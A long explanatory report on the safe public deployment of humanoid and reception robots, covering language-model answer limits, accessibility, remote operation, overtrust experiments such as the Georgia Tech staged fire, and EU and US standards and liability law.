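Like the rest of the behaviour software, the language model should be subject to the separate speed cap and have no direct access to the motors. At most, it may choose from a short list of gestures that engineers have tested. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar division for Google's robot models, which have rules for dialogue, reason about safety before acting, and rely on separate low-level systems to avoid collisions.

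A robot's speech can create a physical hazard by prompting visitors to move. Saying "come closer" invites people past the safety line on the floor, and "don't worry, I can see you" falsely suggests that the robot is aware of them. The robot needs fixed answers, checked by staff, to questions about itself, such as whether it is safe to touch, whether it is recording and whether a person is controlling it. A filter should also block any invitation to approach that is not on an approved list.

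For other questions, the operator can restrict the model to checked material. The robot in *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) gives its model facts about the artworks in the current room, their positions relative to the robot, and a list of the areas visited so far. The software replaces this material whenever the robot enters a new area, which also reduces costs and delays.

Restricting the robot's answers too tightly makes it useless. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) mentions a European art museum whose chatbot played a historical artist and drew its answers from stored documents to prevent errors. It could handle so few questions that a critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless". The operator can avoid this by sorting questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do. The model can talk fairly freely about a painting, while questions about exits, step-free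 routes, allergens, first aid and legal deadlines get fixed answers or a referral to staff. During a fire alarm, the robot should end every conversation and show only the building's official message.

Directions need a separate check because the robot's left is the visitor's right when they face each other, and an arrow on the robot's chest turns with its torso. Directions that use landmarks, such as "past the blue staircase", avoid both problems. If the screen shows an arrow, the software has to calculate its direction from the torso's current angle.

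Language models can sound just as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right, so visitors need another way to judge an answer. The screen can show which document the answer came from, or that staff have not checked the answer. If the software finds no relevant material, the robot should say that it does not know and tell the visitor where to ask.

The robot should hand over to staff in response to simple triggers, such as a repeated question, a word like "hurt" or "lost", or the press of a button on a post out of reach of the robot's arms. These are more dependable than the robot's ability to notice that someone is confused or upset. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, found that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER was better than an older general model at detecting a robot's errors but worse at detailed judgements about social attributes.

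### Visitors who cannot see, hear or read the message

Blind visitors cannot see the robot's gaze, its screen or the line on the floor. A raised strip they can feel underfoot can mark the edge of the robot's reach. A white cane sweeping the ground will not detect an arm outstretched at chest height, which is another reason for an idle robot to keep its arms down. Deaf visitors need the screen to show everything the robot says, including warnings, and a way to type their questions.

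*EN 301549:2021* (2021) lists these needs and others that designers easily forget, including colour blindness, limited reach, limited speech and photosensitive seizures. The Bonn robot's green light for listening and red light for processing would look alike to some colour-blind visitors, so each light should also have a word or symbol. The IEEE report suggests changing how fast lights flash to convey urgency, but fast flashing can trigger seizures. The usual upper limit for screens is three flashes a second.

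Small children and visitors who do not know the local language need pictures and very short sentences. Buttons labelled with each language's own name let people switch without having to read the language on the screen. Some visitors, for instance after a stroke that affects speech, will not be able to use any of these and need help from a person at the desk.

### When a person speaks through the robot

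Prather and Keller expect remote supervisors to be actively involved in places where people are present and unexpected things happen. Supervisors may override the robot's movements and talk to visitors through it. Visitors need to know when this happens, because somebody who thinks they are talking to a machine may mention an illness they would not mention to a stranger on a video link.

Visitors may also overestimate how well a remote operator can protect them. If the video arrives half a second late and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds, a child running at 2 m/s covers 1.4 m during these delays, and more while the operator reacts. The robot's protective sensors must therefore keep working during remote control, and the operator should not be able to switch them off.

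Whatever the law requires, a permanent sign saying that a person "may" be in control is too vague to help. The robot should show on its screen and announce aloud when someone connects, whether they can see and hear the visitor, and when they leave. It should also make clear who that person is. The remote users in *NarraGuide* were visitors on a tour, so a notice that staff were operating the robot would have misled people in the room.

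## What people expect of a human shape

Visitors judge a robot by its body before it speaks. If it has eyes, hands and a mouth, they tend to assume it can see, handle things carefully and understand, because these features and abilities go together in people. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human abilities, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It often creates an expectation gap, the difference between what people think a robot can do and what it can actually do.

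Kwon, Jung and Knepper warned in *Human Expectations of Social Robots* (2016) that better robots could widen the gap between what people expect of a robot and what it can do. When a robot speaks and takes turns like a person, people also credit it with human abilities that it lacks. *MUFaSAA Dataset* (2021) separates what people expect of a robot's work from how natural they expect it to be in conversation. Language models have made robots much easier to talk to, but they do not make a robot's arm stop any sooner.

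### How a wrong idea leads to harm

| What visitors notice | What they may infer | What may be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes that follow them | It sees me and will avoid me | The camera has no link to the arms | They stand within reach |
| Hands with fingers | It can hold things gently | The grip has no safe force limit | A child puts a hand in the robot's hand |
| A friendly voice | It looks after children | Nothing on the robot supervises anyone | A parent leaves a child with it |
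| Fluent answers | It understands the question and knows the building | The language model can invent answers | They follow bad advice |
| Attentive listening | This stays between us | The software stores a transcript | They mention an illness or a family problem |

In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) warn that people who overestimate a humanoid's abilities may come too close and be slow to step in when it malfunctions.

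The evidence for these paths is uneven. The trials with the Booster T1 showed that people accept short distances, but nobody has established that overtrust caused any of the six injuries at shows in China. Many more groups of children without an adult stopped at the Japanese shop when it had a robot, though their parents may have been a few metres away. The experiments described below provide stronger evidence on bad advice. On disclosure, Lemaignan and colleagues argue, without measurements, that choosing to talk to a robot does not mean a visitor has agreed to everything its camera and microphones collect.

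A short visit rarely corrects a visitor's wrong idea about a robot. If a robot gets one answer in ten wrong, a visitor who asks four questions has a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of hearing only correct answers. Visitors who do hear a wrong answer may not recognise it, so most would leave thinking the robot is always right. Safety researchers aim for calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a robot only as far as its performance justifies. A visitor could reasonably trust a robot on paintings and distrust it on fire exits, but would need to know how well it does on each.

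### What the IEEE group's respondents said

In a survey of 50 people for the interaction chapter of Prather and Keller's report, all but one agreed that a robot's looks affect communication. Their most common comment was that a humanoid's looks lead people to overestimate its mobility, awareness, intelligence, emotional understanding and reliability, and how safe it is to stand next to. A less human-looking robot could lead people to underestimate it, which is less dangerous according to the chapter. Flat surfaces, hard shapes and jerky movements make people expect a machine.

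The 12 interviewees wanted humanoids to recognise fear, pain or confusion from tiny facial expressions and tone of voice, and some wanted a companion that moves as precisely as a person. Most also thought that a robot's function should determine its appearance.

These answers show which concerns exist but not how common they are, because both groups were small and neither was a random sample. Even random samples of 50 and 12 people would have margins of error of about 14 and 28 percentage points for a result of 50 percent. One survey question asked how, not whether, appearance can lead to incorrect assumptions. Respondents were also mostly predicting how other people would react. Their own preferences are more direct evidence of the gap, since even some who warned of inflated expectations wanted robots to communicate as well as humans. When asked about safety, respondents wrote mainly about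 physical harm, and the chapter calls psychological safety a blind spot.

### Which features raise which expectations

In 2018, Phillips, Zhao, Ullman and Malle published ABOT, a database of 251 robot pictures, to find out what makes a robot look human. It groups features into four sets: body parts such as torso, arms and legs; facial features such as eyes and mouth; surface features such as skin and hair; and wheels or treads. According to Communications of the ACM, each robot gets a score from 0 (not at all human-like) to 100 (indistinguishable from a human). Body, face and surface features together predict about 80 percent of how human a robot looks to people.

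A single score hides differences that matter to an operator. A bust with a lifelike face and a faceless walking robot with arms could have similar scores, but people would probably expect the bust to see and understand, and the walking robot to carry and catch. In a lecture summarised in Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), Malle argued that researchers should describe a robot's appearance along three dimensions instead of one.

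ABOT measures how human a robot looks, but not what people think it can do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, extended the collection to 300 robots and developed a ten-item questionnaire to measure these expectations. Six items cover whether the robot seems able to detect things and visibly show that it has. The other four cover whether it seems able to respond. An operator could show visitors pictures of two robots and use the first six items to see which one raises higher expectations. But the ratings come from pictures, and a robot that moves and talks will probably raise expectations further.

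### Following a robot that has just failed

The best-known overtrust experiment is a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* Forty-two volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

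In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The result is striking, but the sample is small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has made a mistake, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as a fifth. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in a university study and may have assumed nobody would put them in danger.

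The robot, which had lights and two white arms for pointing, did not look human either. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several participants said the illuminated sign had made it seem legitimate. A label or uniform can therefore create unearned trust even in a robot without a face. A reception robot should not wear anything that looks like a security or fire marshal's badge. Misplaced trust could also spread, because *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in an evacuation tend to form a crowd and follow it calmly.

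Booth and colleagues tested whether students would let a robot into a locked building. They placed a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot without a face, at the doors of two Harvard dormitories and steered it from a hiding place. It asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week before, an email had warned them about thieves. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and displayed the name of an invented delivery company. The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

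| Who met the robot | Request | Let it through |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Plain robot, to leave | 4 of 10 |
| One person | Plain robot, to enter | 3 of 16 |
| A group | Plain robot, to enter | 10 of 14 |
| One person | Delivery robot, to enter | 16 of 21 |
| A group | Delivery robot, to enter | 8 of 10 |

The cookies raised the share of individuals who opened the door from 19 to 76 percent, and groups opened it far more often than individuals. Whether people thought the robot was acting on its own made no measurable difference. Only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter, according to Harvard's engineering school.

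Fifteen individuals or groups mentioned that the robot might be a threat, such as a bomb or a prank, and 13 let it through anyway, probably because they did not take the thought seriously. Booth and her colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, so their figures include people who were curious or amused. People also open doors for human strangers. In a 1999 test at American airports, undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The robot experiment shows that a robot can get past a locked door by asking, but not that people trust robots more than each other.

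Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, compared what people thought of a robot with whether they did as it asked. A home companion robot either worked correctly or made mistakes, then asked participants to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but were not much less likely to do as it asked. Whether they could undo the result mattered more. A robot in a public building should therefore let staff make any request whose result is hard to undo, such as asking a visitor to hand over a document.

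In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow its recommendation, whether it communicated with low or high transparency. The paper suggests that accepting an instruction is easier than checking it. Visitors who ask a café robot about allergens could easily do the same, and they would have less information to check its answer against than people who can rely on their own memory.

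### When people trust too little

Other studies find that trust in a robot can fall quickly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on tasks modelled on construction work, and they became less willing to hand tasks over to it after as few as two errors. An apology with a matching facial expression made people feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. Optimistic participants accepted a single error, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct itself. The experiment tested students in a laboratory on only two kinds of task.

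Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, used a virtual maze in which people chose whether to let a robot guide them. Georgia Tech reports that, in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway did trust such a robot. One plausible reason is that they had little time to decide and saw the robot as an authority. A laboratory test in which visitors stop trusting a faulty robot therefore does not show what they will do when an alarm sounds.

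Distrust affects safety too, because visitors who have heard several false warnings may ignore a correct one that an arm is about to rise. Visitors may also lose trust in a robot that is rude or unresponsive. In *Imagining human–robot encounters*, people wrote 158 stories about meeting a robot at a youth centre, and in the unhappy ones rudeness and unresponsiveness led to distrust. These imagined stories show what people find plausible, not how they behave.

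Many of the effects may depend on novelty, since a robot at the door can interest people at first and annoy them after repeated visits. Expectations may not fall as the novelty fades. *From novelty to necessity* (2025), which follows hotel and restaurant technology over time, reports that customers came to use it out of need instead of curiosity, and expected more emotional intelligence from it. An operator should therefore repeat any test of visitors' expectations after some months.

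### The dispute over the human form

Lemaignan and colleagues argue that humanoids often win trust before anyone has shown them to be reliable. They reason that gaze, tone of voice and gestures, which people use to judge each other, prompt people to read intentions and feelings into a robot that only simulates them. Trust then becomes an emotional reflex instead of a judgement based on evidence, and the result may be "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy machines". They want designers to make a robot's limits and uncertainties plain. They also attribute the move towards human shapes to fashion and investment as much as to need.

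*Responsible Humanoids* is a position paper without new experiments, and it states that its 12 authors mostly represent perspectives from wealthy Western countries. One of them, Lemaignan, works for the robot manufacturer PAL Robotics, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

The argument for a human shape is that people already know how to interpret it. The IEEE report's interaction chapter recommends communication "as human-like as possible" so that untrained people can understand it. Its interviewees also asked for eye contact, natural pauses and realistic hand gestures. Lemaignan and colleagues accept that a human-like form is useful in robots built for autistic children.

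Both sides can be right, because human-like cues help when they match what the robot actually does. A head that always turns before the torso warns people that the body is about to move. Eyes that seem to watch for a toddler can lead people to expect protection that the robot may not provide. Body language is also not always the best signal, since text worked better in the experiment with Spot. A receptionist robot can therefore have a head that turns without having lifelike skin, fingers it never uses, or a face that shows concern.

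In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley, the idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a nearly human one suddenly repels them. Mathur and Reichling found such a valley when they measured how much people liked a large set of robot faces, but trust did not follow the same pattern in their wagering experiments. Mathur told Discover that trust depends more on context than liking does.

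The uncanny valley is weak evidence for either side. Those who favour plainer robots can cite it against very realistic faces, but most robots in public places don't look nearly human enough to cause this unease. A visitor who finds a face creepy may still assume that the robot can see them. Unease also doesn't reliably keep people at a distance, since some come closer to look. Researchers disagree about the cause of the unease. One popular explanation, that people cannot decide whether they are looking at a human or a machine, has failed in experiments. Mathur mentions other research suggesting that faces are especially creepy when some features are more human than others, so a designer should avoid putting realistic eyes in an obviously mechanical face.

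People may also react worse to a robot's errors when it looks more human. *Robot attractiveness and human emotional barriers* reports on three experiments about robots that make mistakes in service jobs. In public settings, very human-like robots caused more disgust than plainer ones because they violated higher expectations, and employees were less willing to accept them. The participants took the perspective of staff, so visitors may react differently. Operators can still expect receptionists to resent a lifelike robot that repeatedly makes mistakes.

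### Attachment in children and isolated adults

Lemaignan and colleagues warn that a humanoid that appears to care about people can encourage uncritical attachment, while a distant manufacturer controls its aims and data. Citing a British guide to the ethical design of robots, they list addiction, social isolation and declining social skills among the possible harms. They also note that some older people who live alone find companion robots unhelpful, infantilising and undignified. A lonely person may not want a robot, so an operator should always offer the option of talking to a person.

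The IEEE interviewees most wanted expressive faces on robots for children and older adults. These groups may also be the most likely to become attached to a robot, so a feature that makes it more appealing could make it riskier. Young children learn how to treat a robot partly by watching adults. In an experiment reported in Popular Science's *In New Study, Babies Think A Silvery Robot Is Human*, babies watched an adult talk and play with a remotely controlled robot for 90 seconds. When the robot turned towards a toy, 13 of the 16 babies followed its gaze. A museum guide who chats with a robot as if it were a colleague may likewise teach children that it sees and understands them.

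The overtrust experiments lasted minutes and tested mostly adults, so they cannot show whether people would become attached to a robot. A single conversation in a museum seems unlikely to cause attachment. Regular visitors are at greater risk, such as an isolated man who comes to the library every day to talk to the robot, or a child who passes it on the way home from school. Staff can notice these visitors without face recognition. The robot should never say that it missed someone, that it will be sad when they leave, or that it can keep a secret. The venue should tell regular visitors before removing the robot.

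### Bringing expectations into line

Researchers have tested several ways to correct expectations, with mixed results. The service experiments suggest that a plainer look helps somewhat, but students still let the TurtleBot in even though it had no face. A robot's apparent purpose can matter as much as its shape, so the operator should choose its name, clothing and signs as carefully as its head. For example, a sign reading "Ask me about the paintings" sets a narrower expectation than one reading "Here to help".

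An opening statement can lower expectations before the robot makes an error. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) describes two online studies with 600 people in total. Short videos gave participants high or low expectations of a Furhat head or of Pepper, the wheeled humanoid. Participants then watched the robot fail at a task, and in half of the cases it explained why. The explanation improved people's opinion of Furhat, especially among those with low expectations, but made almost no difference for Pepper. The participants only watched videos, so it is uncertain whether an opening statement would change how close visitors stand.

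In the Georgia Tech experiment, an experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. Telling people about a robot's limits may therefore not be enough. A statement of limits should concern a specific action and come just before visitors need it. For example, "I cannot see people behind me. Please stay in front of the line" is more useful than "I am only a robot" because it tells visitors what to do.

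It is sensible for a robot to show uncertainty, but this is unreliable on its own, since people in the healthcare experiment still followed the robot when it was more transparent. In the doctoral thesis *Human-System Communications for Expectation Mismatch*, Ngo (2026) found that spoken and visual explanations were about equally good at making a robot's behaviour less surprising. In a driving simulator, an apology alone did not change how people felt, and they wanted the system to do something more. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests setting an error threshold at which the robot asks a person to confirm or switches to a safer mode. At a reception desk, the threshold could be two failed answers in a row.

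Demonstrating a robot's limits is promising because the volunteers in the staged fire began to doubt the robot only when it failed in front of them as they were deciding what to do. Most demonstrations do the opposite. Lemaignan and colleagues criticise staged shows, including those at research conferences, for feeding the myth that general-purpose humanoids are almost here. A museum guide could instead stand behind the robot and wave, to show visitors that it does not react, and then ask it a question it cannot answer. This takes less than a minute, and a child who cannot read a sign can understand it, but nobody appears to have measured whether it makes people keep a safer distance.

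## Standards and laws for robots among the public

To reassure a museum, a supplier will often send a list of standards that its robot meets. The listed documents can differ greatly in legal force, and several of the most important ones for humanoids in public places are still drafts.

### Advice, presumption and law

A voluntary standard is technical advice that nobody has to follow unless a contract requires it. Committees of manufacturers, test laboratories, researchers and public bodies write it, and an organisation such as ISO publishes it. After an accident, a court may use it to judge what a careful manufacturer would have done.

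EU product laws are binding, but they mostly set goals and leave the method open. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), the machinery regulation contains the mandatory health and safety requirements, and harmonised European standards supply most of the technical detail.

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and whose reference it has published in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the robot meets the legal requirements covered by the standard unless they can show that it doesn't.

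Suppose the law requires that a robot's neck must not crush fingers, and a harmonised standard allows gaps of up to 4 mm. A manufacturer whose gap measures 3 mm can point to the standard. One that prefers a 10 mm gap and a force limiter may use them but has to prove that the design is safe. If the standard doesn't cover falls, neither manufacturer gets a presumption of conformity for what happens when the robot falls over.

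For most machinery sold in the EU, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The presumption of conformity therefore does not mean that an independent inspector has seen the robot. If the manufacturer relied on harmonised standards, the declaration has to name them, so a museum should ask for this document first.

### ISO 13482 and its critics

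ISO 13482 is the standard that comes closest to covering a robot receptionist. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, chiefly mobile servant robots, wearable or supporting robots that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It lists hazards such as moving parts, instability, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot, and gives protective measures for each. The manufacturer must try to eliminate a hazard through design before adding safeguards, and may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains.

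In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) argued that ISO 13482:2014 is not enough for robots among pedestrians and called for a new standard. They found that it does not adequately address crowds, social norms such as the distance people keep from each other, or people's misbehaviour towards robots.

Robot behaviour in crowds is hard to standardise because stopping, the usual safe response, can itself cause harm. A robot can safely stop for one person in an empty corridor, but if it stops in a stream of visitors leaving a show, the people behind may trip over it, and if it swerves around one person it may drive into another. Social norms vary between countries and buildings, so a committee can hardly reduce them to one number. Misbehaviour is easier to fit into existing methods than crowds or social norms, because machine safety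 already requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse. Researchers have recorded people abusing a robot in a Japanese shopping mall, so manufacturers cannot claim that a child kicking a robot is unforeseeable.

According to DIN's *Robotics*, the German standards institute's entry for the project, a revision began in November 2021 and the title has changed from "personal care robots" to "service robots". National bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft in July 2025. The final draft was still awaiting formal approval in June 2026, and there is no sign that ISO has published it since, so the 2014 edition remains current.

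The new edition partly answers the criticism, and seems to do better on which robots the standard covers than on how people behave around them. According to its abstract, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers robots in personal and commercial use, so a robot receptionist in a shop is no longer a borderline case. It also considers the conditions under which people and robots touch, which matters in crowds because a robot there cannot avoid every contact. But the abstract does not mention crowds, social norms or abuse. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft on which the national bodies voted, contains no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people. Compliance with either edition does not prove that anyone has tested the robot in a crowd.

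### Robots that balance, and other drafts

| Standard | Robots it covers | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Risk assessment and protective measures for listed hazards | Published |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | The same approach, with more on contact and functional safety | Final draft |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Speed limits and obstacle detection by size class; allowance for misuse | Published |
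| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Protection against all significant hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Robots outside ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Second working draft, April 2026 |
| IEEE P7027 | Robots that people deal with repeatedly in homes, families and schools | Recommendations on emotional dependency and related risks | Project approved, June 2026 |

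An ISO standard normally passes from working draft to committee draft, public enquiry, final draft and publication. By June 2026, almost two years after its public enquiry began, ISO 13482 had not reached the last stage. If ISO 25785-1 moves at the same pace, it could easily take until 2028 or 2029.

ISO 25785-1 is the first standard written for machines that may fall over when they lose power. ISO's draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, limits the standard to an "industrial environment", meaning a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A remote-controlled humanoid walking around a museum is therefore excluded on both grounds. For non-industrial settings, the draft refers manufacturers to ISO 13482.

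This exclusion is sensible, but a supplier may later advertise a walking robot as meeting "the humanoid safety standard" without mentioning that the standard does not apply to a shopping mall. A second part, on deploying such robots in a particular workplace, is due to follow, but it will also concern industrial robots.

ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, could eventually fill some gaps. Its scope includes service robots that deal with people of any age or ability and is not limited to industrial sites. However, it excludes every service robot that ISO 13482 covers and every industrial robot that ISO 10218 covers. ISO classes it as a generic standard, one that deals with safety aspects common to many machines, and a standard for a specific kind of machine normally takes precedence over it. A walking receptionist robot could fall under ISO 25874 only if ISO 13482 turned out not to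 apply.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The main law for a moving robot in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's compliance guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, though some older summaries give 14 January.

The Regulation covers almost anything with linked parts, at least one of which a motor moves for a specific purpose. A bust with a motorised neck is therefore machinery, but a face on a fixed screen is not. The Regulation exempts equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks. A general-purpose humanoid hired for an amusement park should not qualify for this exemption, because its maker did not build it for that use alone, but an animated figure designed for a single ride probably would.

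Several legal requirements for machinery are difficult for a two-legged robot to meet. Machinery must be stable enough not to overturn or fall, a power failure must not create a dangerous situation, and an emergency stop must halt the danger as quickly as possible without adding new risks. A fixed bust or a stable wheeled robot can meet all three by stopping. A walking robot that collapses when it loses power meets none of them unless something else keeps it from falling on people. The law does not ban walking robots, but it requires the manufacturer to prove that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no harmonised standard explains how to do so.

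Wheeled robots that drive themselves must also meet rules for autonomous mobile machinery. They must either work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices, or detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby. Only detection is realistic in a museum.

#### Stress and planned actions

Unlike most machine safety laws, the Regulation covers how a robot communicates. Certifico, an Italian publisher of compliance guides, reproduces the passage, which is part of the ergonomics requirements. Where relevant, machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must respond to people adequately, for instance through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. It must also communicate "what it is going to do and why" in a way operators can understand.

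Under this requirement, a robot must respond to "people", which includes visitors, but must communicate its planned actions only to "operators". The Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A visitor who presses a button to start a conversation is arguably an operator, but a bystander about to be hit by the robot's arm is not, although the bystander needs the warning more.

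The passage is also unclear about which robots it covers. A language model frozen before delivery does not change while it talks to visitors, so a manufacturer could argue that its behaviour is not self-evolving. The passage clearly does not cover a robot that plays back a fixed dance.

The Regulation addresses psychological stress in two places. The ergonomics section requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's stress as far as possible. The section on moving parts requires them to prevent dangerous contact, and stress caused by interacting with the machine, in ways suited to spaces that people and machines share, and it does not limit this protection to operators. It therefore covers a visitor frightened by a robot that swings towards them, although the Regulation gives no way to measure the fright and sets no limit for it.

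Standards may supply some of this detail. *Signed, sealed, delivered*, an article from the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC, reports that the Commission's request for new machinery standards includes the ergonomics of physical and psychological stress and of cognitive workload. The European Trade Union Confederation particularly welcomed this. Its interest suggests that the first standards will be about people who work beside a machine all day, so they probably won't settle how long a museum robot may stare at a child.

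#### Who checks the safety software

The Regulation requires an independent assessment when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. A robot would need this assessment if it relied on such a system to stop its arm before hitting someone, but normally not if it used a conventional laser scanner instead. This is a further reason to keep face tracking out of the protective system.

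Manufacturers must also ensure that later changes to safety software can be traced for five years, and that self-evolving machines keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies with the law. A national inspector can request them, but the Regulation does not entitle an injured visitor to see them.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

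The AI Act was originally going to regulate AI safety components in machinery directly, on top of the Machinery Regulation. Amendments in July 2026 ended most of this overlap. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, explains that the amendments moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, a list of product safety laws. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to products under Section B.

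The AI requirements will instead come through machinery law. According to another law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Commission has to transfer them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the legislators empower it to adopt, in time to apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements are the main EU safeguard for AI systems that prevent robots from hitting people.

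| Date | What changes for a public robot in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive starts to apply to products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone AI systems, including permitted emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements reach AI safety components in machinery through delegated acts |

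The last two dates come from the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice of the amendments' final approval. The date of purchase matters because, under the dates in the table, a robot that the manufacturer places on the market on 15 December 2026 falls under the new liability rules but the old machinery rules.

Two other parts of the AI Act apply to talking robots, whatever their physical form. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age or disability in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would clearly cover a robot that pressed lonely pensioners to hand over their savings, but probably not one that told a child it would be sad when the child left. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an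 AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require anyone to disclose that a person is speaking through the robot, although data protection law requires the operator to tell visitors who is processing their data.

### Liability after an injury in the EU

Machinery law determines whether a robot may be sold, while liability law applies if it hurts someone. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly treats software as a product, so a fault in a robot's gaze-control software counts as a defect, as a broken gear does. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

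The Directive covers death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Because psychological damage must be medically recognised, a child who needs therapy after a robot falls on them could also claim for that harm, but a visitor who only found the robot upsetting could not.

The Directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents and data. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Such a rule would have strengthened the position of the Xiangyang girl's family, which never received the robot's log, at least against the manufacturer. The accident also shows the Directive's limit, because the museum blamed a wrong command by the operator, and an operator's mistake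 is not in itself a product defect. The family would have had to argue that a robot for use among children was defective because one wrong command could make it kick.

Claims against the museum fall under national negligence rules and generally depend on whether it took reasonable precautions. The museum can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially changes the robot outside the manufacturer's control, in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Changing the opening greeting would not make it liable in this way, but adding a hugging routine to a robot sold for answering questions could well do so, and the museum should get the manufacturer's written agreement first.

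The Directive is less clear about wrong answers. Software is a product, but the Directive's recitals exclude information as such, like the content of an e-book. If a robot sends a wheelchair user to a staircase and they are hurt, they will argue that the language model is defective software, and the manufacturer will say the answer is only information. Courts have not yet decided which view is correct. A visitor who loses money because a wrong answer made them miss a filing deadline has no claim under the Directive, which does not cover purely financial losses.

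### The United States

The United States has no federal law requiring approval of a public robot before its first use, but three institutions cover parts of the problem.

UL 3300 is a voluntary standard, and a certificate shows that an accredited laboratory has tested a particular model against it. Certification usually also involves later inspections at the factory. It can become necessary in practice because an insurer, a landlord or a local electrical inspector may refuse a machine without it. A certificate covers the tested configuration, so an operator should ask whether it still holds after the supplier has updated the movement software. For a walking robot, the operator should also ask whether the laboratory tested what happens when someone cuts the power, because speed limits and obstacle detection do not address that.

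OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has no standard for humanoids. It relies on general machine rules and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised serious hazards. It also requires approval by a recognised laboratory for much of the electrical equipment that employees use. These duties protect employees, such as a receptionist working beside the robot, and protect visitors only when the same precautions happen to cover them.

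The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) mostly has powers over products that have already reached the market. Under the law it enforces, consumer products include articles for people's enjoyment in schools or in recreation, but not articles that consumers do not customarily buy, use or enjoy. A humanoid sold to households clearly qualifies. A 70 kg machine that only companies can rent is a more debatable case, although the Commission could argue that it qualifies because children enjoy it at shows. Where the law applies, manufacturers and sellers must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of learning of it. The Commission can then seek a recall.

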